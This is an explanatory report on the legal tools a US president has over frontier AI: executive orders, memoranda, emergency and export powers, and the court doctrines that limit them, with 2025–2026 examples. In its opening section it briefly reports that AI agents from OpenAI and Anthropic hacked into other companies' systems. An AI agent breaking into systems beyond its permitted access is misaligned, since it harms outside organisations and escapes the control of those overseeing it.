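# How US presidents can govern frontier AI through executive orders, emergency powers and intelligence briefings

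## The powers and institutions involved

A US president can act on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, without a new law from Congress. The president's options range from instructions to civil servants to orders that expose a private company to criminal penalties. Two actions taken ten days apart in June 2026 fall near opposite ends of this range.

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, telling several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Developers choose whether to submit a model, and section 3(c) rules out any reading that would require a licence to develop or release one. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's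 letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he forbade the company to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, according to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models*.

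Trump needed no special power to order the tests, because he directs the executive agencies, but Lutnick needed a law that lets the government restrict what a private company does with its own product. He cited statutes that allow export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. Most of the legal dispute over presidents and AI is about whether an existing statute authorizes such restrictions on a company.

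The White House treats frontier models as a security matter in 2026 largely because of what they can do to computer systems. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release for that reason. In December, federal officials warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, though the officials saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI and Anthropic have also both reported that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. But the administration also believes that excessive regulation could weaken the US against China, its main competitor, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*

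### What a president can sign

Presidents have issued executive orders since George Washington, yet neither the Constitution nor any statute defines them. No statute grants a general power to issue them either, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress. The orders are usually directed at the government itself. In Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, for example, Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). The order does not restrict what companies call the technology.

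A proclamation is much the same kind of document as an executive order. In 1957 a House committee distinguished them roughly by audience, with executive orders mostly governing officials and proclamations mostly concerning private individuals, but presidents have not always followed this distinction. Trump issued his first-term travel restrictions twice as executive orders and then as a proclamation, and the Supreme Court did not comment on the change of form when it ruled on them. The label matters where Congress has specified one, as in immigration law, which lets the president suspend the entry of foreigners "by proclamation".

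A national security memorandum goes to named officials. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, deals with AI in the national security agencies and has fifteen addressees, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director. Presidents can keep such memoranda secret from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013) explains that a presidential directive can be "born classified" because it need not appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and that National Security Council staff keep it in their own files. President Joe Biden's AI memorandum of October 2024 had a public text and a classified annex, which the White House (2024) said covered, among other things, adversaries' use of AI. Some directives are oral, and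 the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* includes these in its overview.

Companies don't have to obey a presidential memorandum to officials, but it can still hurt them. In NSPM-11, Mondaq reports, Trump directed agency heads to terminate agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A company that sells to the Pentagon could lose its contracts for such conduct.

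An emergency declaration gives the president access to powers that Congress has placed in other statutes for use in emergencies, more than 100 of them according to Richards. The declaration compels nobody by itself, and the president exercises those powers through further directives. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 governs how a president declares, renews and ends an emergency. The most important of the statutes granting emergency powers for AI is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president block or regulate transactions with a foreign interest after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Presidents commonly declare the emergency and first use the powers in a single executive order.

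The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law, holds that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title. A reader assessing any given document therefore needs to look for the source of authority behind it.

### Where the authority comes from

The president's power comes from the Constitution and from statutes. Article II of the Constitution makes the president head of the executive branch and commander in chief, and courts have long read it as giving him primary responsibility for foreign affairs. President Harry Truman relied on his role as commander in chief when he ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in 1948. Any other power the president uses must be delegated power, which Congress gives to the president or an agency by statute.

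The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 shows how delegated power works. Congress authorised the president to put national-defence contracts ahead of others and to allocate materials, but he may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump found that meat and poultry met these criteria. He then delegated the power over contracts to the Secretary of Agriculture and directed him to keep the processing plants running. A president who wanted to use the DPA on an AI company would follow similar steps, starting with the statute's terms and any required finding.

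A presidential directive has no legal force over anyone outside the government unless the Constitution or an act of Congress supports it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum meant to give effect to a ruling of the International Court of Justice had no legal effect, because the president could point to neither source of authority. This was so even though the matter touched foreign relations, where the president's powers are widest. Richards observes that few executive orders, especially on domestic matters, rest on the Constitution alone. An American AI developer is a private domestic company, so a president who wants to bind one will nearly always need a statute. Judges assess claims of presidential authority with a test that dates from 1952, when the Supreme Court struck down Truman's seizure of the steel mills.

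Congress also controls appropriations, so a president cannot use an executive order to spend more than Congress has provided. Signing an order does not guarantee its result either. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of Barack Obama, who in his first week in office signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The facility was still open fifteen years later.

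### Signing, publishing and revoking

President John F. Kennedy set the procedure for executive orders in 1962. The White House Office of Management and Budget circulates a draft to interested agencies, and the Office of Legal Counsel checks that it is lawful. The Office of the Federal Register then looks for clerical errors before the president signs. Agencies often fight over the wording, and three rounds of comments are common. But the procedure is only an executive order, with no penalty for skipping it, and presidents have issued significant orders without following it.

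The government must publish executive orders and proclamations in the Federal Register, except those that bind only agencies and their staff or that lack "general applicability and legal effect". An order can take effect before it is published. Memoranda appear in the Register only if the president decides that they have general legal effect, and Richards cites a scholar's argument that a president can avoid the duty to publish just by giving a document a different title. But some statutes, including the National Emergencies Act, make publication a condition of using the powers they grant, and a court may be unwilling to enforce a rule against someone who had no notice of it.

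A president can cancel a predecessor's directive by signing a new one, with no vote or waiting period. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors in April 1992 to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. AI policy has followed the same pattern. Soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump ordered officials to terminate Biden's measures on advanced models, as Klare notes in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026). With NSPM-11 he replaced Biden's AI memorandum, then about twenty months old, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Revoking a directive takes a day, but unwinding the rules and contracts agencies have made under it takes longer.

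Congress can make an order last by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with several rounds of sanctions on Russia. It can also cancel an order that rests on delegated power, or refuse to fund it. Congress rarely cancels orders, because the president who signed one can veto the bill that would cancel it. One study that Richards cites found that Congress had modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

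### Who does what

Most of the work falls to a small number of bodies.

- The National Security Council (NSC) brings the president together with his senior foreign, defence and intelligence officials. Its staff and committees prepare his decisions and settle disputes between departments.
- The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the US intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton, a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator, took the post on 3 August 2026. On 4 October Trump also put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's role.
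- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyses foreign intelligence, including intelligence on other countries' AI programmes.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides which AI models pass the classified cyber threshold in the June order. In December 2026 the agency urged operators of national security systems to upgrade their encryption, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported.
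- The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which grants and refuses licences.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in Commerce, tests AI models. It has no licensing power over the companies that build them.
- The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, buys AI for the armed forces and can shut a supplier out of its contracts. The NSA is part of it.
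- The intelligence committees of the House and Senate oversee the intelligence agencies and receive classified reports from them. The Senate committee also questions nominees, and it held Clayton's confirmation hearing in July 2026.

### Classification and "need to know"

Much of what these agencies learn about AI is secret, and the rules on secrecy also rest largely on presidential directives. Executive Order 13526, which Obama issued in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm that disclosure could do to national security: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background check, that it can trust a person with material up to a given level. To read a particular file, the person must also have a "need to know", which means that an official has determined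 that they need the information for a government task. Agencies keep the most sensitive material, such as reports that would reveal a human source, in compartments with separate access lists.

The cyber benchmark in the June order is classified, and agencies share its assessments with developers "as appropriate". So a company may learn that its model has crossed the threshold while most of the engineers who built it cannot see the test.

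### The instruments compared

The government also has two instruments that don't involve ordering a company to do anything about its models. The first is its power as a customer. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court declined in April to pause the designation, though a separate judge had blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude. The second is the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

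Export controls worked faster than either. Anthropic disabled its two models within hours of Lutnick's letter, and the department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, eighteen days later (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President's signature, resting on the Constitution or a statute | Agencies; companies only where a statute reaches them | On signature | Any sitting president; Congress, if the order rests on delegated power; courts |
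| Proclamation | As for an executive order; some statutes require this form | Private persons, where a statute reaches them | On signature | As for an executive order |
| National security memorandum | President's signature, sometimes in secret | The officials it addresses; companies indirectly, through contracts | On signature, with months of agency work to follow | Any sitting president; Congress, in part through funding |
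| Emergency declaration with IEEPA | Declaration of an emergency over a foreign threat | People and firms under US jurisdiction that deal with the foreign interest | Same day | The president; Congress, subject to veto; courts; lapses after a year without renewal |
| Defense Production Act | A national-defence need, with extra findings for some powers | Companies that receive an order or a demand for information | Days to weeks | The president or the agency; Congress, by changing the Act; courts |
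| Export-control directive | Commerce decision that an item needs a licence | The company, and others who would transfer the item | Hours, in June 2026 | Commerce or the president; Congress, by statute |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | Agency finding that a supplier is a risk, or a decision to end a contract | Agencies and their contractors | Days to months | The agency or the president; courts |
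| Voluntary accord | Signatures of the president and the companies | Nobody in law | First deadlines after three months | Any signatory, by walking away |

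## How courts test a president's unilateral action

A company that believes a president has exceeded his powers can ask a federal court to block his order. The judge usually begins with a framework that Justice Robert Jackson set out in the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the United Steelworkers announced a strike. President Truman feared that it would hold up the war effort, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the steel mills and keep them running. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 also allowed him to order the workers back for eighty days. But a Republican Congress had passed that law over his veto and many people saw it as anti-labour, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. In the trial court,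 the government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, relied only on inherent executive power, not on any statute. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* reports that he told the judge that courts could not control how a president used that power in an emergency.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, found that no statute authorised the seizure and that the president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property at home to prevent a strike. Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power when writing Taft–Hartley. Jackson agreed with the result, but his separate opinion was less absolute than Black's. He sorted presidential actions by how they relate to what Congress has done, and later courts have mostly followed his approach.

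Suppose a president bars anyone from releasing an AI model above a certain capability level in the US without a licence from the Commerce Department. Jackson's first category covers a president who acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. If Congress had passed an act allowing Commerce to license frontier models, the president would have his own powers plus all those Congress can delegate, and courts would strongly presume that the order was lawful. A developer challenging it could win only by showing that the federal government as a whole lacked the power, for instance because licensing violated the developer's freedom of speech.

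If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the order falls in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The president can then rely only on his own constitutional powers, though he may share authority with Congress, or it may be unclear which of them holds it. The licensing order would be hard to defend, because nothing in Article II obviously lets a president stop a private company from releasing a product in the United States. An order covering only the models that run on military networks would be much easier to defend, because the president commands the armed forces.

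If Congress had debated licensing, rejected it and set up voluntary testing instead, the president's power would be at its "lowest ebb". He could rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had laid down other procedures and Truman had not followed them. Congress has power over interstate and foreign commerce, so the licensing order would almost certainly fail.

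A modern president would probably cite a statute rather than repeat Baldridge's argument, and would claim that the action falls in the first category. The two sides would then dispute what the statute means.

### When Congress's silence counts as consent

A president can also gain authority when Congress has long tolerated a practice. In the steel case, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that a "systematic, unbroken, executive practice" known to Congress and never questioned could help define executive power, as vLex's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* recounts. The Supreme Court relied on this kind of history in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981).

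In January 1981 the US secured the release of more than 50 Americans whom Iran had held hostage for over fourteen months. The agreement moved American companies' claims against Iran out of US courts and into international arbitration, and President Ronald Reagan then suspended the pending lawsuits. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that said Iranian organizations owed it more than $3 million, argued that he had no authority to do so.

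The Court held that IEEPA authorised the president to cancel the legal holds that companies had obtained on Iranian assets and to send the assets back, but that neither IEEPA nor any other statute authorised him to suspend the lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway. Presidents had settled citizens' claims against foreign governments by executive agreement for well over a century, and Congress had passed laws to help distribute the proceeds, which the Court took as acceptance of the practice. The Court also noted that the companies could still bring their claims elsewhere.

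Presidents have not made a practice of licensing the release of software inside the US, so an AI licensing order has no history of congressional acquiescence to support it. A president could make a better argument from acquiescence for controls on exports of sensitive technology, which go back decades. But in Dames & Moore v. Regan (1981), the justices said repeatedly that they were deciding as little as possible, and in 2026 a majority of the Court called the case "exceedingly narrow".

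### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

When a president does cite a statute, the major questions doctrine may affect how judges read it. The doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. Courts are most suspicious when an agency claims to have discovered a sweeping new power in an old law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the government pointed to a statute that let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" the rules of student loan programmes. The Court refused to read those words as permission to cancel $430 billion of debt. It had already refused to read a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as permission to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million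 workers.

Both of those cases concerned domestic policy. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) raised the question of whether the doctrine also applies to emergency powers and foreign affairs. It is now the most important ruling for anyone planning to govern AI under an emergency statute.

In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. He changed the rates often, and the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent at one point. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" importation, and the government argued that a tariff is a way of regulating it. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

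Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. They reasoned mainly from the statute's text. "Regulate" is one of nine verbs in the relevant clause, and none of the other eight concerns raising revenue. The government could not name any statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. When Congress has delegated power over tariffs, it has used words such as "duty" and usually set limits on the rate, the duration or the procedure.

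The six justices disagreed about whether to apply the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it. They considered it significant that no president had previously used IEEPA, enacted in 1977, to impose tariffs, and that the sums at stake were far larger than in earlier cases. Roberts also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine, arguing that Congress has more reason to guard its powers when a president can gain them by declaring an emergency. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because the statute's ordinary meaning settled the case. She counted 99 combinations of verb and object in the clause and noted that, on the government's reading, only one would let the president raise money.

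Gorsuch and Barrett both joined Roberts's opinion in full, but they differ over what the major questions doctrine is. Gorsuch treats it as a safeguard for the separation of powers that requires Congress to speak clearly before it gives away a major power. Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute sensibly, and she accepts that less obvious clues in the text and context can be enough to show that Congress granted the power. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, points out that Barrett's approach makes the next case harder to predict, because the outcome depends heavily on the particular statute and the scale of the action.

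Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He thought "regulate importation" plainly covered tariffs, which presidents have long used to control trade. He also argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. The Court had never applied it to a foreign affairs statute, he wrote, and Congress deliberately writes such laws broadly because it cannot foresee the crises a president will face. He added that if the justices had demanded clear authorisation in *Dames & Moore*, Reagan would almost certainly have lost.

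Kavanaugh then counted three justices who had applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, three who did not accept it at all, and three dissenters who would not apply it to foreign affairs. He concluded that six members of the Court would not apply it there and that the question remained at least open. The count is right, but it helps a president less than it seems to, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson voted against Trump without the doctrine. A president defending an AI order would still have to persuade at least two of the six justices who ruled against the tariffs.

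*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues against Kavanaugh's exception. Courts traditionally defer to presidents on foreign affairs because a crisis abroad calls for expertise, speed and secrecy. The early uses of IEEPA fit that rationale. Jimmy Carter froze Iranian assets to pressure Tehran over the hostages, and George H. W. Bush embargoed Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. Recent presidents have used the same kind of statute to reshape the domestic economy. According to the note, they present the measures to voters as industrial policy but defend them in court as foreign affairs. An order against a model that foreign hackers were using to break into power stations would resemble the early uses, while an order to stop several American companies releasing models because of a general race with China would be much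 closer to the tariffs.

### Reading a licensing power into an old statute

No court has yet ruled on whether an old statute lets a president license AI models, but a developer could use the reasoning in *Learning Resources* to argue that it doesn't. A general licensing scheme would be a new use of IEEPA or the DPA, which are both decades old, and the economic stakes would be very large. Congress has also generally been explicit when it wanted an agency to approve a technology in advance. Operators of civilian nuclear reactors need a license under the Atomic Energy Act, and drug companies need the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell a new medicine. A judge could ask, as Roberts did about tariffs, why Congress would have hidden such a power in general words. The Mercatus Center had already objected that Biden's AI order stretched the DPA beyond its purpose to regulate AI.

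The best reply is that the Court ruled on taxation, and licensing is a much more ordinary form of regulation. The majority said it was not defining the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. It described IEEPA's verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and the statute allows a president to act by means of "instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Kagan gave import quotas and quarantines as examples of what the power covers. A president could therefore argue that licensing foreign access to a model is the kind of control Congress meant to allow, even though Congress was not considering AI when it passed IEEPA in 1977.

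Gorsuch also accepted that the doctrine may carry less force where the president and Congress have overlapping powers, as they do over the armed forces, which could help a president. In the tariff case, the president had conceded that he has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime, so he could rely only on the statute. But if intelligence showed that an adversary's military was about to use a particular model in cyberattacks, a president could claim that the statute supplemented his authority as commander in chief.

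Del Terzo applies this distinction to export controls on technology. A president has no inherent power to stop a company selling civilian products abroad, so controls on commercial AI depend on the statute. Controls on technology with clear military uses are plausibly linked to the president's own powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is also more specific than IEEPA, because Congress wrote it to replace controls that had rested on emergency declarations for years. Del Terzo still thinks the Act's broad reference to foreign policy may not be clear enough to support the largest measures.

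On this reasoning, a president has a fairly good case for requiring a licence before foreigners can use a model with demonstrated military value, but a much weaker one for requiring a licence before an American company can release a model to Americans. Many real orders would fall in between, because a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) releases it at home and abroad at once. A judge would have to decide whether the order's real purpose was to restrict foreign access or to control the domestic market.

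### Security claims and secret evidence

The government would probably defend such an order by saying that the model was dangerous, and might add that the proof was classified. Judges seldom reject that kind of claim outright. The leading authority for their caution is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, partly because of his criminal record, and he lost his job. He appealed to a civil service board, but the Supreme Court held that the board could not review the reasons for the denial, because predicting whether someone will leak secrets is a judgement for the executive. The Court added that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution and doesn't depend on a statute.

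The holding in *Egan* is narrower than the general deference on security matters that government lawyers often cite it for. Egan wanted the government to trust him with its secrets, while an AI developer facing a licensing order wants to use its own property. The Court also limited its remarks about judges' reluctance to intervene to cases where Congress has not provided otherwise.

*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) is closer to the developer's position. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several wind farm projects in Oregon, near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, found a security risk, and Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute bars courts from reviewing a president's decision to block a deal, but the federal appeals court in Washington,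 D.C. held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. It ruled that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process because it had not let the company see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president decided.

The ruling gave Ralls no right to the classified evidence, and no court decided whether the wind farms were a threat. An AI company could face the same problem if officials restricted a model because of its score on the classified cyber benchmark, since the unclassified file might contain little more than their conclusion. Judges can read secret evidence without showing it to the other side, but they then hear only the government's explanation of what it means. The same appeals court has allowed this when groups challenged their designation as terrorist organisations.

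In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court avoided the problem of secret evidence. Courts had blocked Trump's earlier attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, and in 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app in the US unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The government defended the law partly with classified material that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The justices upheld the law without dissent, but said they had relied only on the public record. Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad they had, because he thought secret evidence in court raised obvious constitutional concerns.

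The public record was enough for the government to win the TikTok case. The Court accepted that China could use the data of some 170 million American users for espionage, and it gave substantial deference to predictions about a risk that had not yet materialised. A president who restricted an AI model would want the same deference, because much of the danger would lie in the future. But the Court was reviewing an act of Congress that named the company, and it deferred partly to Congress's judgement. A president acting alone under an old statute could not count on as much deference.

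### What a lawsuit can achieve

A plaintiff must first have standing, which means a concrete injury that the government caused and a court can remedy. A developer whose model the government has restricted will have little trouble showing this. Its customers may also qualify if they can show lost business, but a citizen who only disagrees with the policy will not. Secret measures are harder to challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts lacked standing, because they could not show that it was doing so or was about to. A company that suspected a secret directive had lost it a contract could face the same objection.

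The plaintiff must also choose the right court. The toy company Learning Resources and another small business sued over the tariffs in a district court and won, but the Supreme Court threw their case out because only the Court of International Trade had jurisdiction. The Supreme Court ruled on the merits in a parallel case that five other small businesses and twelve states had brought in the trade court.

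The slowness of the courts is a greater problem. Trump announced the first IEEPA tariffs on 1 February 2025. Two trial courts ruled against the tariffs in May (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but judges put those rulings on hold during the appeals. Importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, more than a year after the first announcement. The Court did not say how the government should return the money, and Justice Kavanaugh warned that refunds were likely to be a "mess". An AI company that loses customers during a ban may get no compensation, because the federal government is immune from most claims for damages unless Congress has agreed to them.

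A court can act much faster in an urgent case. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, and then a preliminary injunction that lasts while the case continues. To get the injunction, a company must show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the balance of interests, including the public's, favours it. Courts give national security great weight in that balance. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training, to protect marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the limits it was asked to review, largely because senior officers had said that these restrictions would make sailors less ready for war.

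Relief may also be narrower than it used to be. Before 2025, a single district judge could issue a universal injunction, which stopped the government from applying a policy to anyone. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a dispute over Trump's order on birthright citizenship, six justices held that Congress had probably never given courts that power. An injunction should now go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The ruling left class actions available and did not decide whether courts can still set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

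For frontier AI, the effect of an injunction depends on who sues. If ten developers need licences and one wins an injunction, the other nine may still need licences until they bring their own cases or join a class. If the government has restricted a single developer and that developer wins, it can restore the model for all its customers. But if the developer obeys the restriction and only a customer sues, winning may help the customer very little, because an injunction against the government does not oblige the developer to restore the model.

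Developers often have good reasons to obey. They risk criminal penalties if they ignore an order and later lose in court, and they may need the same officials to approve exports or buy their products. Companies sometimes accept the risk, as Anthropic did when it went to court over its exclusion from government purchasing. But Anthropic obeyed Lutnick's letter, and the government lifted those restrictions after eighteen days, which would have left little time for a ruling. Even in 1952, when the courts moved unusually fast, the steel companies waited twenty-two days for their first injunction, and an appeals court suspended it the same day.

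## What ordinary executive orders have done about frontier AI

Most of the AI orders presidents have signed since 2023 give companies no grounds to sue. Presidents have used them to make federal officials test models, write guidance, change what the government buys or invite companies to cooperate. A president doesn't need an emergency to do this, and usually doesn't need a specific statute. In his orders of December 2025, June 2026 and September 2026, Trump cited only his general authority under the Constitution and federal law, without naming an act of Congress.

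### Biden's order and its removal

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It gave about fifty federal bodies more than a hundred tasks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security had to try using AI to find flaws in government software. Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers. Guidance issued in March 2024 also required them to check AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety.

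Those tasks bound only officials, so Biden had to rely on statutes for the parts of his order aimed at companies. He invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for a planned rule that would make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained powerful models on their machines. When he left office, the Commerce Department had proposed both rules but finalized neither.

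Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a batch of orders (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gives three White House advisers 180 days to produce an action plan (Federal Register, 2025). Trump also told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The plan, published in July 2025, called for removing regulations that hold the technology back, according to the fact sheet for the June 2026 order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence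 Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

Order 14179 imposed no duties on private companies. Much of the administrative structure Biden had set up survived it. The White House budget office replaced his guidance in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers and a list of minimum safeguards for high-impact uses. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute, which it had announced within days of Biden's order, and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Biden's demands on companies were less durable because they depended on a president wanting to keep using the statutes.

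In July 2025 Trump also used the government's position as a customer by ordering agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer can refuse these terms and still sell to everyone else, though maintaining one model that meets them may be cheaper than maintaining two. A second order that month invited companies to form consortia and propose packages of American chips, models and applications for export, with federal support for the winners. The only statute cited in the order's text, as given in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, is the one that lets a president delegate his functions to other officials.

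### The order against state AI laws

By late 2025 several states had passed AI laws, and Trump wanted a single national policy. Congress had declined to provide one, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

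He could not simply cancel the state laws. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law. Congress can therefore override ("pre-empt") a state AI law by passing a statute, and an agency can sometimes do so with a regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject. A president's instruction to his own officials is neither a statute nor a regulation, which is why the memorandum in *Medellín v. Texas* could not displace Texas's rules on criminal appeals.

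So Trump told his officials to pressure the states in other ways. The Attorney General had thirty days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States on that list could lose some of the money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme, and agencies had to consider whether they could make other grants conditional on a state not enforcing its AI laws. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for ways to pre-empt state rules under the statutes they already administer, and told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

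Each of these arguments has a legal weakness. The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. It can also argue that federal law pre-empts a state law, but it must identify a federal law that does so, and Congress has passed no general AI statute.

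The threat of losing grants might frighten a state sooner than a lawsuit would. Congress can attach conditions to federal money if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the spending, but a president can't add conditions that Congress did not authorise. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against Trump on this ground when he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. A state that lost broadband money over an AI safety law would have a similar and fairly good case, because Congress approved the money for internet connections.

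The order may have made some legislators more cautious, but it did not stop them. Ten months later, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described a wave of state laws that require transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. It also noted that California had just created a process for validating AI auditors.

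### The June 2026 order, clause by clause

Trump returned to the testing of frontier models with Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked sixteen months earlier. The new order is almost entirely about computer security, whereas Biden's covered subjects ranging from civil rights to competition.

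Section 2, on defence, gave agencies thirty days to start strengthening military and civilian networks. It also required the civilian cyber agency, CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury also had thirty days to form a clearinghouse with companies that volunteer. Its members find software flaws, check that they are real and coordinate the repairs, so that several teams with powerful models don't all scan the same code.

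Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA sixty days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. NIST had only a consulting role.

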